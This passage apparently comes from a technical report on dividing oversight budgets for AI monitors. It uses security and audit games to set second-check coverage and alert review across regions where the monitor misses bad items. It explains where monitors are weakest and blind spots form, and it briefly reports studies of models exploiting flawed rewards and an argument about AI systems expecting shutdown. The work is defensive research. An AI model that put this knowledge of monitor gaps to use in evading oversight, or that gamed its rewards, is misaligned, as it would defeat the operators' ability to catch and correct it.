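An operator also has to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure, such as misses in a format that nobody listed. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the probability that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The method again uses bets that stay valid however often the tester checks the results. Testing can stop once the upper bound on the probability falls below a chosen limit.

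The researchers tried the method on records of people using AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, they needed 3,045 sessions on average, each with a correct label. Using an AI model to label most sessions and checking only a sample reduced the correct labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943.

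The guarantee depends on future use resembling a known mix of tasks. An attacker can change that mix by repeatedly exploiting a failure that testing missed. Even with a bound of 1%, testing could miss a weakness as common as Region D, which carries 1% of the invented traffic. Li, Hays and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for how severe failures are, so a rare failure could still do great harm. An operator can use the bound to judge how often ordinary users will run into something new, but needs separate tests of rare formats to judge what an attacker could do with them.

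## Dividing a fixed checking budget among regions

An operator that has measured its monitor's miss rate in each region can decide where to use second checks. In the invented example, it could put them in Region A, which carries 80% of the traffic, put them in Region D, where the monitor misses 60% of bad items, or spread them evenly. Police forces and border agencies make similar choices about patrols and searches, and game theorists have worked out how to make such choices against an opponent who studies the defences before acting.

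### How a security game works

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with too few guards to protect every target commits to a randomized schedule. An attacker then picks a target, knowing how often the defender protects each one but not where the guards will be on any given day.

Each target has four payoffs, because each player's result depends on whether a guard is covering the target when the attacker strikes. This example comes from *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues:

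| Target | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the defender has one guard. If the guard always stands at Target 1, the attacker goes to Target 2 and the defender loses 10. Always guarding Target 2 is better, since the attacker then goes to Target 1, where the defender loses nothing. The defender does better still by guarding each target half the time. The attacker then expects 0 at either target, and the defender expects 5 if the attack is on Target 1 and −5 if it is on Target 2.

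The usual solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one the defender prefers. This assumption is reasonable because the defender can bring about that choice by guarding Target 2 slightly more than half the time. Target 1 is then the attacker's better option, and the defender expects almost 5.

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) points out that being able to commit to a randomized plan never hurts a defender. Committing to a fixed plan can hurt, just as announcing "rock" loses a game of rock, paper, scissors.

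Los Angeles International Airport began using a system based on these games in August 2007 to decide where police put vehicle checkpoints and when dogs patrol its eight terminals. The US Federal Air Marshal Service followed in October 2009 with a system that schedules marshals on international flights. These uses are good evidence that the method is practical, but attacks on airports are too rare to tell whether the method prevents them.

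Kim and colleagues proposed in 2026 to apply the same games to AI oversight. They suggest using them to divide reviewers among subjects, choose which training data to audit for tampering, and assign AI models to tasks. They acknowledge that an attacker would rarely know the whole auditing policy. But parts of it may leak, and a policy that works against a well-informed attacker is likely to work against a less informed one.

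Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and it lists some serious obstacles. Nobody has measured the payoffs, and the range of tasks is open-ended, whereas an airport has a fixed list of terminals. Both problems are smaller for an operator that has already divided its traffic into regions and tested the monitor in each, because the regions are the targets and the miss rates supply much of the payoffs.

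### The attacker's gain in a region

With miss rate *m*, coverage *c* and a second check that never errs, a share *m*(1 − *c*) of bad items gets past both layers. If a success in the region is worth *v* to the attacker, the expected gain is

*v* × *m* × (1 − *c*).

In security-game terms, the attacker gains nothing from a covered region and *v* × *m* from an uncovered one. If we also assume that the operator loses whatever the attacker gains, the operator's best choice is the minimax allocation, the division of the budget that makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible.

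The minimax allocation is still a sound choice when the coverage is secret and an attacker who reasons well has to work it out. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* notes that when one side's gain is the other's loss, minimizing the greatest expected damage also gives a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

An attacker who gets caught may also lose something, such as an account. Suppose this loss is *p* in every region and success is worth *v* everywhere. If *x* is the chance of success, the expected gain is *xv* − (1 − *x*)*p*, which still rises with *x*. The penalty therefore doesn't change which region is best for the attacker or how the operator should divide the budget. But it can make the expected gain negative in every region. For example, an attacker whose best chance of success is 20% should give up if *p* is more than a quarter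 of *v*.

### The coverage formula

Suppose the operator wants to hold the attacker's gain to at most *t* in every region. Where *v* × *m* is already below *t*, no second checks are needed. Everywhere else, the operator needs just enough coverage to make *v* × *m* × (1 − *c*) equal to *t*. Solving for *c* gives

*c* = max(0, 1 − *t* / (*v* × *m*)).

Kiekintveld and colleagues derive a more general version that allows the attacker to gain or lose something at a covered target. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) derive a formula of the same form for audits of people who might misreport their circumstances to get benefits.

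The budget determines *t*. If covering a region completely costs *k*, coverage *c* costs *k* × *c*. Setting the total cost equal to the budget *b* and rearranging gives

*t* = (sum of *k* − *b*) / (sum of *k* / (*v* × *m*)),

where both sums run over the regions that receive any second checks. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing the Game to Play*, give the equivalent formula for targets that all cost the same to cover.

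The operator still has to find out which regions belong in the sums. With four regions it could try the possibilities by hand, but Kiekintveld and colleagues give a method that works for any number of regions.

### Adding regions one at a time

The ORIGAMI algorithm (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference) starts with the target most attractive to the attacker and raises coverage there until a second target is equally attractive. It then raises coverage on both, keeping them equally attractive, until a third target matches them, and continues adding targets this way until the budget runs out.

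This example uses the invented miss rates and assumes that success is worth 1 in every region. It also assumes that every region takes the same amount of checking to cover and that the operator has enough budget to cover one completely. The operator can split that budget among the four regions, so their coverages must add up to 100%.

Without second checks, the attacker would choose Region D, which has a 60% miss rate. Second checks on half of Region D use half the budget and lower its miss rate to 30%, equal to that of Region C, the next highest.

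Region B comes next, at 5%. Lowering both C and D to 5% would take 83% coverage in C and 92% in D, or 175 points in total. That exceeds the budget, so the remaining 50 points go to C and D, and Regions A and B get none.

To keep the two regions equal, the operator has to give Region C two points of coverage for every one it gives Region D. Each point lowers the attacker's gain by 0.3 percentage points in C but by 0.6 in D. Region C therefore gets 33 of the remaining points and Region D gets 17. The final coverage is 33% in C and 67% in D, and 20% of bad items get through in each. The formula gives the same answer:

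*t* = (2 − 1) / (1/0.3 + 1/0.6) = 0.20.

No other division does better against this attacker. Getting below 20% would take more coverage in both C and D, but the budget is used up. Moving checks between C and D would make the region that lost them more attractive, and moving them to A or B would protect regions the attacker doesn't want.

Randomization matters because if the operator had to choose one region and cover it completely, the best choice would be Region D, and the attacker would move to Region C and succeed 30% of the time.

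The algorithm's main advantage is that it works with one coverage figure per target instead of every possible assignment of guards, of which there are about 17 trillion for 100 targets and 10 guards. Shi and colleagues describe a faster version for long lists of targets, but an operator with a few hundred regions could do the calculation in a spreadsheet.

### When every region costs the same

An operator that wanted the lowest average miss rate would instead put the whole budget into Region A, assuming that bad items are spread across regions in proportion to traffic. Covering a region completely then lowers the average by the region's share of traffic times its miss rate, which is 1.6 percentage points for Region A, 1.2 for C, 0.75 for B and 0.6 for D.

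These are the shares of bad items that get past both layers under each plan, using the invented figures:

| Region | No second checks | Lowest average | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| B | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Average | 4.15% | 2.55% | 3.35% |

The minimax allocation cuts the worst-region miss rate from 60% to 20%, but its average miss rate is 0.8 percentage points higher than the lowest achievable. It's the better choice if more than about 2% of bad items come from attackers who know where they're most likely to succeed.

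An operator unwilling to give up 0.8 points can compromise by setting a ceiling on the miss rate and using the rest of the budget to lower the average. With a ceiling of 30%, the operator would cover half of Region D and half of Region A, for an average miss rate of 3.05%.

Equal costs are natural in the problems these games were designed for. A police team protects an airport terminal whether the terminal is busy or quiet. An operator's costs are similar if it pays specialists by the shift. To check a third of the items in some language as they arrive, it needs a reader of that language on duty a third of the time, even if few items arrive.

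Some social media platforms staff their moderation teams similarly. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of human moderators for each language with the number of posts in that language. On X, Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian despite having 78 times as many posts, according to The Media Leader. This might be because X set a minimum team size for each language, or because it understaffed Italian.

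### When every item costs the same

If an AI model does the second check, or a reviewer is paid per item, covering a busy region costs more than covering a quiet one. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, by Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016), adapts security games to this situation. It models passenger screening at US airports, where an attacker chooses which category of passenger to pose as. Staff have to screen harmless passengers too, so an attacker's chance of getting a particular type of check is the number of those checks assigned to the category divided by the number of people in it.

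Suppose the operator in the invented example can check 4% of all items. Nearly all items are unflagged, so we can treat this as 4% of the unflagged ones. If the operator spreads the checks evenly over these items, Region D's miss rate falls only from 60% to 57.6%.

For the minimax allocation, we can use the same formula with each region's share of traffic as its cost:

*t* = (0.05 − 0.04) / (0.04/0.3 + 0.01/0.6) = 0.067.

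Out of 100,000 items a day, the operator would check about 3,111 of the 4,000 in Region C (78%) and 889 of the 1,000 in Region D (89%). About 6.7% of the bad items in each region would get through. With uniform checking, the operator would have to check 89% of all traffic to get Region D down to 6.7%.

A similar plan now gives the lowest average. Checking an item lowers the expected number of misses in proportion to the miss rate in its region, so the operator should check every item in Region D and use the rest of the budget in Region C, where it is enough to check 75% of the items.

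| Region | Uniform checking | Lowest average | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9% | 2% | 2% |
| B | 4.8% | 5% | 5% |
| C | 28.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| D | 57.6% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Average | 3.98% | 2.65% | 2.68% |

The plan with the lowest average miss rate has a worst-region miss rate of 7.5%, only 0.8 percentage points above the minimax plan's. An operator that doesn't know how many of its attackers are strategic can choose either plan without losing much. Uniform checking is far worse than both plans, on average and in the worst region.

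Additional checks become much less effective once the rare regions are well covered:

| Share of all items checked | Lowest achievable worst-region miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 30% |
| 4% | 6.7% |
| 4.25% | 5% |
| 13.7% | 2% |
| 57% | 1% |

Below 5%, the operator has to start checking Region B, which has three times as much traffic as C and D together. Below 2%, it has to check Region A as well, and improving the monitor may be a better use of money than more checks.

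The table assumes a perfect second check. If the check catches only a fraction *q* of the bad items it inspects, the coverage needed to hold the attacker's gain to *t* is 1/*q* times as high, and even 100% coverage may not be enough. With *q* at 80%, complete coverage of Region D still lets 12% of its bad items through. In the invented example, covering all of D and 75% of C uses exactly the 4% budget and leaves both at 12%. A larger budget wouldn't lower the worst-region miss rate. In this situation, ORIGAMI stops when it reaches full coverage of any target in the group it is covering.

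### Why the two aims sometimes conflict

An operator lowers the average miss rate fastest by spending first where each dollar prevents the most misses. If a region has a share *w* of the bad items and a miss rate *m*, and covering it completely costs *k*, each dollar spent there lowers the average by *w* × *m* / *k*. When every region costs the same to cover, *k* doesn't affect the ranking, and the busiest region can come first even if the monitor reads it well. When cost and bad items are both proportional to traffic, *w* / *k* is the same for every region, so the ranking depends only on *m*. The operator then starts with Region D, which has the highest *m*, as it would against a strategic attacker.

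The two plans still differ slightly. Increasing coverage in a region lowers the average at a constant rate until the region is fully covered, so an operator minimizing the average finishes Region D before starting on C. An operator facing a strategic attacker should start on C as soon as the two regions are equally attractive to the attacker, then raise coverage in both to keep them equally attractive.

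The agreement depends on every item costing the same to check, which may not hold for rare formats. Suppose an item in Region D takes a reviewer five times as long because someone has to decode it by hand. A dollar spent in Region C then lowers the average miss rate more than a dollar spent in D, so an operator minimizing that average would use the whole budget to cover C completely and leave 60% of bad items in D undetected. The minimax allocation would cover 62% of Region D and 23% of C, leaving 23% of bad items undetected in each. An operator should therefore measure how long second checks take in its worst regions before assuming that a plan designed for the average will also deter attackers.

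*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends a version of the ranking by benefit per dollar for people reviewing language model outputs. It argues that review priority should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could act on it, how much it matters and what the review costs. This makes sense for ordinary errors, which don't change in response to the reviews. Against an attacker who can see the ranking, the operator also has to consider the outputs just below the cut-off.

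### When some successes are worth more than others

So far, every success has been worth the same. This may be wrong because, as Kim and colleagues note, an AI system may make mistakes more often in coding than in medicine, but the medical mistakes can do far more harm. An operator who divides traffic into regions by subject should give those regions different values.

The high value of a successful attack can justify second checks even in a region where the monitor works well. Suppose success in Region B is worth five times as much as elsewhere, perhaps because a customer there uses the model to process payments. Without second checks, the attacker's expected gain in B is then 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, almost as much as in C. If every region takes the same amount of the budget to check fully, the operator should cover 63% of D, 26% of C and 11% of B, which limits the attacker's expected gain to 0.22,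 up from the earlier 0.20.

The change is much larger when checking each item uses the same amount of the budget. Region B has 15% of the traffic, so covering it uses up the budget quickly. More than half of the checks would go there but would cover only 15% of its items. The attacker's best expected gain would rise from 0.067 to 0.21. Splitting Region B would probably help, since the operator could then concentrate the checks on the payments traffic.

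Brown and colleagues found a similar benefit from finer categories in simulations of airport screening. Basing screening on both a passenger's risk level and their flight gave better protection than using risk level alone. In an example with five flights, the coarser plans protected one flight adequately and left another vulnerable.

If regions differ only in language, a successful attack may do much the same harm in all of them, but the attacker may succeed less often or get worse help in some. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested models in English and 12 Southeast Asian languages in *DeepSEA*. They classed eight of those languages as low-resource, meaning that little text is available to train on. Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash solved 99.2% of school maths problems in English and 96.4% in the low-resource languages. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 93.2% to 36.2%.

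If we treat maths accuracy as a rough measure of how useful a model is to an attacker, success in Region C would be worth 97% as much as elsewhere with the Google model and 39% as much with the small one. This is how the minimax allocation changes when every region costs the same:

| Value of success in Region C | Coverage of C | Coverage of D | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as elsewhere) | 33% | 67% | 0.20 |
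| 0.97 | 33% | 67% | 0.20 |
| 0.39 | 16% | 84% | 0.10 |

The discount halves the coverage that Region C needs if the operator runs a small model, but makes almost no difference if the operator runs a frontier model.

Other tasks show larger gaps. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash scored 93.0 when translating text through chains of high-resource languages and 79.4 with low-resource ones. Han and colleagues also found a bigger drop in reading comprehension (from 87.9 to 81.7 for Gemini-3.7-Flash) than in maths. An operator should choose a task that resembles the misuse it worries about.

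There are two reasons not to rely heavily on such a discount. The scores may overstate an attacker's handicap, because Han and colleagues had the models reason in the language of each problem and found that they generally did better when working through English. The handicap is also shrinking. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, average translation scores for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. An operator that lowers coverage because its model is bad at a language should reconsider whenever it upgrades the model.

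These results cover languages but not the rare formats and encodings in Region D. If success in Region D were worth only a third as much to the attacker as success elsewhere, the attacker would prefer Region C, and the operator should reverse its priorities and cover 60% of C and 40% of D. The attacker's expected gain would then be 0.12 in both regions, but 36% of bad items in Region D would still get through. When the value of success differs by region, the minimax allocation equalizes the attacker's expected gain rather than the miss rate, so reporting only the worst-region miss rate will make a sensible plan look bad. But if success in Region D turned out to be worth as much as elsewhere, the attacker would gain 0.36 there.

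### Turning coverage into actual checks

A coverage of 67% doesn't specify which items to check, so the operator also needs a way to choose them. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that a defender whose guards can each protect any one target can achieve any set of coverages within its budget by randomizing over complete assignments of guards to targets. In the example where every region takes the same effort to check, a single team could draw lots before each shift, with a two-thirds chance of checking Region D and a one-third chance of checking Region C.

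The probabilities can be public, but the random draw of what to check has to stay secret until the shift is over. The EPA ran its air monitors one day in six but published the dates, so polluters could know in advance which days would be unmonitored.

Where possible, drawing lots separately for each item is safer than drawing once for a whole shift. A single bad item in Region D gets through 20% of the time under either method. But if an attacker needs five successes in one shift and the monitor's misses are independent, separate draws let all five through with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. If the team covers either the whole shift or none of it, the probability is 1/3 × 0.6⁵, or about 1 in 39. Separate draws are easy for an AI model, but a human specialist may have to work in shifts.

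The formula also treats all reviewer hours as interchangeable, but a reviewer who reads Khmer may be unable to decode a rare file format. Both Kiekintveld and colleagues and Brown and colleagues extend their models to resources with different abilities. The operator then needs a linear program, a standard method for optimizing under several constraints. It minimizes *t* while keeping the attacker's gain in every region at or below *t* and each group of reviewers within its available hours. Reviewers will also spend some of those hours on items the monitor flags.

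When every item costs the same, the operator should fix the probability of checking each item and let the number of checks vary with traffic. If Region D's traffic doubled one day and the number of checks there stayed the same, coverage would fall from 89% to 44%, and the share of bad items getting through would rise from 6.7% to 33%.

The minimax allocation gives Regions A and B no second checks. This is correct if the miss rates are right, but the operator would stop collecting evidence about whether they still are. It could instead use a tenth of its budget to check a random 0.4% of items in every region. In the invented example, this would provide 320 checks in Region A and 60 in Region B for every 100,000 items across all regions, but it would raise the worst-region miss rate from 6.7% to 9.2%.

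## Deciding which alerts people review

Second checks look for bad items that the monitor didn't flag, but flagged items can also get through, because a monitor that reads millions of items may raise more alerts than people can investigate. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff opened patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday. Software that looked for improper access raised more than 30,000 alerts a day, far more than the privacy officers could handle.

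If an operator automatically blocks every flagged item, each false alarm stops a harmless request. If the operator instead lets flagged items through unless a reviewer steps in, it catches an attacker only when the monitor flags the item and a reviewer gets to the alert. The chance of catching a bad item is then (1 − *m*) × *r*, where *m* is the monitor's miss rate and *r* is the share of alerts that people review, assuming that reviewers recognize bad items when they see them.

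### A million items and 2,000 reviews

Suppose a million items arrive in the four invented regions, and the monitor has the invented false alarm rates below. Bad items are so rare that nearly all alerts are false.

| Region | Items | False alarm rate | Alerts | Bad items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800,000 | 0.5% | 4,000 | 98% |
| B | 150,000 | 1% | 1,500 | 95% |
| C | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 | 70% |
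| D | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 40% |

The operator has enough staff to review 2,000 of the 11,500 alerts it receives. If reviewers pick alerts at random, they review 17.4% of the alerts in each region. They catch 17% of bad items in Region A but only 7.0% in Region D, because the monitor flags a smaller share of the bad items there.

To make the chance of catching a bad item the same everywhere, the operator has to review a larger share of alerts where the monitor flags less. That common chance is the number of reviews divided by the sum, over all regions, of alerts divided by detection rate:

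2,000 / (4,000/0.98 + 1,500/0.95 + 4,000/0.70 + 2,000/0.40) = 12.2%.

Dividing 12.2% by each region's detection rate gives the share of alerts to review, which is 12% in A, 13% in B, 17% in C and 31% in D.

This is the minimax allocation if success is worth the same in every region, but it costs more on average than the earlier plans for second checks did. If bad items follow the traffic, the lowest average comes from spending all 2,000 reviews in Region A:

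| Region | Random review | Minimax | All reviews in Region A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.0% | 12.2% | 49% |
| B | 16.5% | 12.2% | 0% |
| C | 12.2% | 12.2% | 0% |
| D | 7.0% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Average caught | 16.7% | 12.2% | 39.2% |

In this calculation, Region A has 80% of the bad items but only 35% of the alerts, so reviewing an alert there is far more likely to find a bad item than reviewing one elsewhere. The minimax plan catches more than the Region A plan only if strategic attackers send over 69% of the bad items. That threshold was about 2% for second checks with equal costs per region.

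That 69% assumes a fixed number of strategic attackers, which is doubtful if attackers can learn that nobody reviews alerts in three of the four regions. An operator could compromise by using half the reviews for the minimax plan and half for Region A. This would catch 31% of bad items in A, 6% in each of the other regions and 26% on average.

With about 6,550 reviews, the operator could look at every alert in Region D and catch 40% of bad items in each region. Hiring more reviewers beyond that can't raise the figure for Region D, because the monitor never flags the other 60% of bad items there. The operator would need second checks or a better monitor to find them.

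### Audit games and the price of punishment

Even a 12% chance of getting caught may deter people if the punishment is severe enough. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds punishment to the standard security game. Its main example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records.

The defender can audit one of several targets and chooses the probability *p* of auditing each. It also chooses a punishment rate *x* between 0 and 1. The attacker sees both choices and picks a target, where the expected payoff is

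*p*(*U*ₐ − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*U*ᵤ.

Here *U*ₐ is the attacker's payoff, before any punishment, if the defender audits the target, and *U*ᵤ is the payoff if the defender doesn't. The defender has its own payoffs for the two outcomes and also loses *a* × *x*, where *a* is a constant. It loses this whether or not it catches anyone, because the loss represents things like the fearful atmosphere that harsh penalties create at work.

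Suppose there are two identical targets, and the defender audits each half the time. If a violation goes undetected, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1. If it is detected, neither gains or loses anything before the punishment, *x*, is applied. The attacker therefore expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × *x* from attacking, which is positive until *x* reaches 1. The defender also loses *a* × *x* by setting the punishment at *x*, whether or not anyone attacks. If *a* is 0.2, the defender loses 0.5 with no punishment and 0.6 with *x* at 0.5, because the attacker still attacks. With *x* at 1, the attacker no longer gains by attacking, and the defender loses only 0.2. Of these three levels, the moderate punishment is the worst for the defender.

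The same pattern makes the general problem awkward to solve. A computer can't stop increasing *x* as soon as the results get worse, since they may improve again later. For any fixed *x*, however, a linear program gives the best audit probabilities. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, therefore suggest trying many closely spaced values of *x* and keeping the best result. They also allow for several auditors who can each check only some targets, as when a manager audits only her own staff.

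In the million-item example, an attacker with a 12.2% chance of getting caught should give up once the loss from getting caught is more than 7.2 times the gain from success. Under random review, the loss would have to be more than 13 times the gain to deter an attacker in Region D. A suspended account is probably too small a loss to deter someone who can easily open another.

### What could punish an AI model

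For an untrusted model, the most direct equivalent of a fine is training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets up a game between a "solver" model that answers questions and an "auditor" model that decides whether to send an answer for closer inspection. The penalty for a bad answer is an update to the solver's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that makes such answers less likely. This can work even if the solver never reasons about getting caught.

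Stronger penalties can reduce auditing in this game without reducing misbehavior. When the solver behaves well, auditing finds little, uses resources, and raises false alarms, so training pushes the auditor to audit less. At the point where neither side gains by changing, the audit rate is the solver's extra gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between its reward for a good answer and its reward for a caught bad one. If the gain is 1 and the difference is 4, the auditor checks 25% of answers. If a stronger penalty doubles the difference, the audit rate falls to 12.5%, but the solver misbehaves as often as before because its rate depends only on the auditor's rewards.

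Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting both models' rewards during training. In an experiment with a small coding model, this reduced hallucinations by 52% compared with the best alternatives they tested, but hallucinations aren't attempts to evade a monitor. An operator that uses human reviewers can avoid the drawback more simply by committing to a review rate and keeping to it, though it must then pay reviewers who may find almost nothing for months.

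Frequent audits may also deter a model better than rare ones with large fines. In a simple theory of deterrence, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 should deter as well as a 5% chance of a fine of 20, since the expected fine is the same. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested this by auditing models at random during training. The share of comparisons that a judge decided in the model's favour rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency. Auditing 2% of answers with a fine of 50 barely raised this share (67.2%, against 66.6% with no audits), although it halved a separate index of how much the model exploited its flawed reward.

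If reviewers catch a model misbehaving mostly in English prose, training on those cases may teach it to behave well there but have little effect on its behaviour in rare formats, which the monitor reads worst. This is another reason to review some alerts in every region, even when those in Region A are the most productive.

Penalties that rely on a model's own expectations are more speculative. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider future systems that pursue long-term goals of their own. In a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research organization, they argue that such a system would already expect people to turn it off, so threatening to punish it would not deter it any further. Their argument depends on what the system expects to happen if it behaves. A model that expected to keep running if it behaved would have much more to lose than one that expected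 its operator to replace it next month anyway.

### Drawing the order of the queue

The audit game doesn't say what to do when the number of alerts changes from day to day. Yan and colleagues deal with this by giving the auditor a policy for working through the queue:

1. The auditor sorts alerts into types, such as "employee and patient share a surname", and uses old logs to estimate how many harmless alerts of each type to expect.
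2. It sets a budget threshold for each type, which is the most it will spend on that type in a day.
3. Each day it draws an order of types at random, using probabilities chosen in advance.
4. Reviewers work on the first type until they reach its threshold or run out of alerts. They then move to the next type and continue until the day's budget is gone.

Potential attackers know the thresholds and probabilities but not the day's draw. Each one chooses a patient's record to open or opens none. The chance of catching an improper access is the probability that it raises an alert of some type, multiplied by the average share of that type's alerts that reviewers investigate. If the alert types are regions, this is the earlier formula, (1 − *m*) × *r*.

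For example, suppose there are two types with 10 alerts each, enough staff for 10 reviews, and a threshold of 8 for each type. Reviewers investigate 8 alerts of whichever type comes first and 2 of the other. If both orders are equally likely, every alert has a 50% chance of review. On a day with only 2 alerts of one type, reviewers investigate both and 8 of the other type. A fixed split of 5 reviews each would have left 3 reviews unused.

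Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best policy, even when the order of alert types is fixed. Yan and colleagues therefore start with high thresholds and lower them step by step as long as the result improves. On a small artificial case with four alert types, this came within about 1% of the best possible result after trying 2.5% of the possible threshold combinations. The best policies in that case drew from only four of the 24 possible orders.

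They then simulated attackers using 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's access logs, with seven alert types and a sample of 50 employees and 50 patients. They compared their policy with three others:

- A random order of types, with the same thresholds as their own policy.
- Random thresholds, with the best order for those thresholds.
- A fixed order that starts with the type of violation that does the most damage and investigates as many of its alerts as possible.

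Their policy clearly did best overall. Reviewing alerts in a fixed order, the most natural way to run a queue, tended to do very badly because attackers could predict which alerts would go unread. Ninety reviews a day, less than a quarter of the average number of daily alerts, were enough for their policy to deter every simulated attacker. The policies ranked similarly in a second simulation with 1,000 credit card applications.

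These results support randomizing the queue, but they don't show how many reviewers a real operator needs. Yan and colleagues chose the attackers' gains and penalties and call them "ad hoc". The simulated attackers were also perfectly rational and acted only once. An attacker who needs several successes would face more risk. With a 12.2% chance of getting caught each time, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 48% chance of getting caught at least once.

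With only 20 reviews a day, the computed policy gave four of the seven alert types no reviews. Those types become what *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) calls a blind spot, like regions that get no second checks. The auditor should therefore keep a few reviews for those alert types.

Yan and colleagues fix the thresholds and the probability of each order in advance. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) let the policy change with the backlog, and assume an attacker who can see that backlog and every past investigation. Their program trains the best attack it can find against the current policy, then the best policy against the attacks found so far, and repeats. In tests on fraud and network intrusion, the resulting policy beat simpler ways of ranking alerts, and it still did in nearly all cases where some assumptions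 about the attacker were wrong.

### Attackers who act together

Das and colleagues reverse the usual assumption that an indifferent attacker picks the option the defender prefers. In their model, many benefits applicants respond to the audit policy at the same time. If several stable outcomes are possible, the model assumes the applicants settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

In one of their examples, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Anyone caught falsely claiming the higher payment pays a penalty of 4. If the auditor checks a share *p* of the higher claims, a false claim is worth 2 − 4*p* to someone in the lower group, and an honest claim is worth 1. The two are equal when *p* is 25%. The auditor's payoff is then 1.875 if everyone is honest but only 0.25 if everyone in the lower group lies. Checking slightly more than 25% makes honesty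 the better choice for the lower group, which rules out the 0.25 outcome at almost no extra cost.

A fixed number of audits makes coordination more dangerous. Suppose there are 100 such applicants and the auditor can do 20 audits. If everyone is honest, only 50 people claim the higher payment, so each has a 40% chance of an audit and nobody gains by lying. If all 100 claim it, the chance falls to 20% and lying becomes worthwhile. Both outcomes are stable, and the auditor can't tell in advance which will occur. Das and colleagues show that no policy can rule out the outcome where everyone claims the higher payment unless the auditor can do more than 25 audits.

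If many attackers move to the same region together, they add alerts there, and with a fixed number of reviewers, each alert is less likely to be reviewed. The operator should plan for more alerts than it would expect from past logs, and review slightly more than the calculated minimum when deterrence depends on the review rate.

### More flags without more deterrence

Making the monitor more sensitive in Region D can lower the chance of catching a bad item when reviews are limited. Suppose a lower threshold raises detection there from 40% to 60% but also raises the false alarm rate from 20% to 50%. Region D then produces 5,000 alerts instead of 2,000. If the operator still has 2,000 reviews and divides them so that a bad item is equally likely to be caught in every region, that likelihood falls from 12.2% to 10.1%. The operator would need about 7,900 reviews before the more sensitive setting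 helped.

If the operator instead kept detection in Region D at 40% and halved its false alarm rate to 10%, the chance would rise to 14.4%. When reviewers are scarce, a change to the monitor helps only if it lowers a region's number of alerts divided by its detection rate.

Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, using a mathematical model of a regulator and a firm. The firm decides whether to adopt a harmful practice. If the regulator detects and punishes the practice, the firm can stop or pay to redesign it so that the regulator has to detect it again. Depending on the costs, the firm complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator detects it, or keeps redesigning the practice indefinitely.

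Better automated detection can end the cycle of redesigns, but only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount. Below that amount, the regulator may detect more violations and do more work while the total harm stays the same. The required investment rises if the firm can also use AI to make redesigning cheaper. When there are too few people to review everything the AI flags, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

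This result is theoretical, so operators can't use it to find the critical amount. But it fits attackers who respond to a block by trying another format. If each new attempt takes little effort, a somewhat better monitor may lead to more confirmed violations without reducing misuse. The number of confirmed violations is therefore a poor measure of success.

A crowded queue also delays review, which matters especially if an agent can do damage while an alert waits. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models people reviewing AI-assisted work, finds that congestion depends on both the average review time and how much review times vary. Suppose one reviewer receives eight alerts an hour at random times and each takes six minutes. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 12 minutes. If 90% of alerts take two minutes and 10% take 42, the average review time is still six minutes, but the average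 wait rises to an hour. An operator could therefore assign separate reviewers to alerts that need lengthy decoding, so that those alerts don't hold up the rest.

### Keeping some reviewers in reserve

The number of alerts can also jump suddenly. Suppose a product update doubles the false alarms in Region A to 8,000 while the operator still has 2,000 reviews. If reviewers pick alerts at random, the chance of catching a bad item in Region D drops from 7.0% to 5.2%, although nothing has changed in that region. If the operator reserves reviews for each region under the minimax plan, Region D stays at 12.2% and only Region A's chance falls, to 6.1%. With about 500 extra reviews for such days, the operator could bring Region A back to 12.2%.

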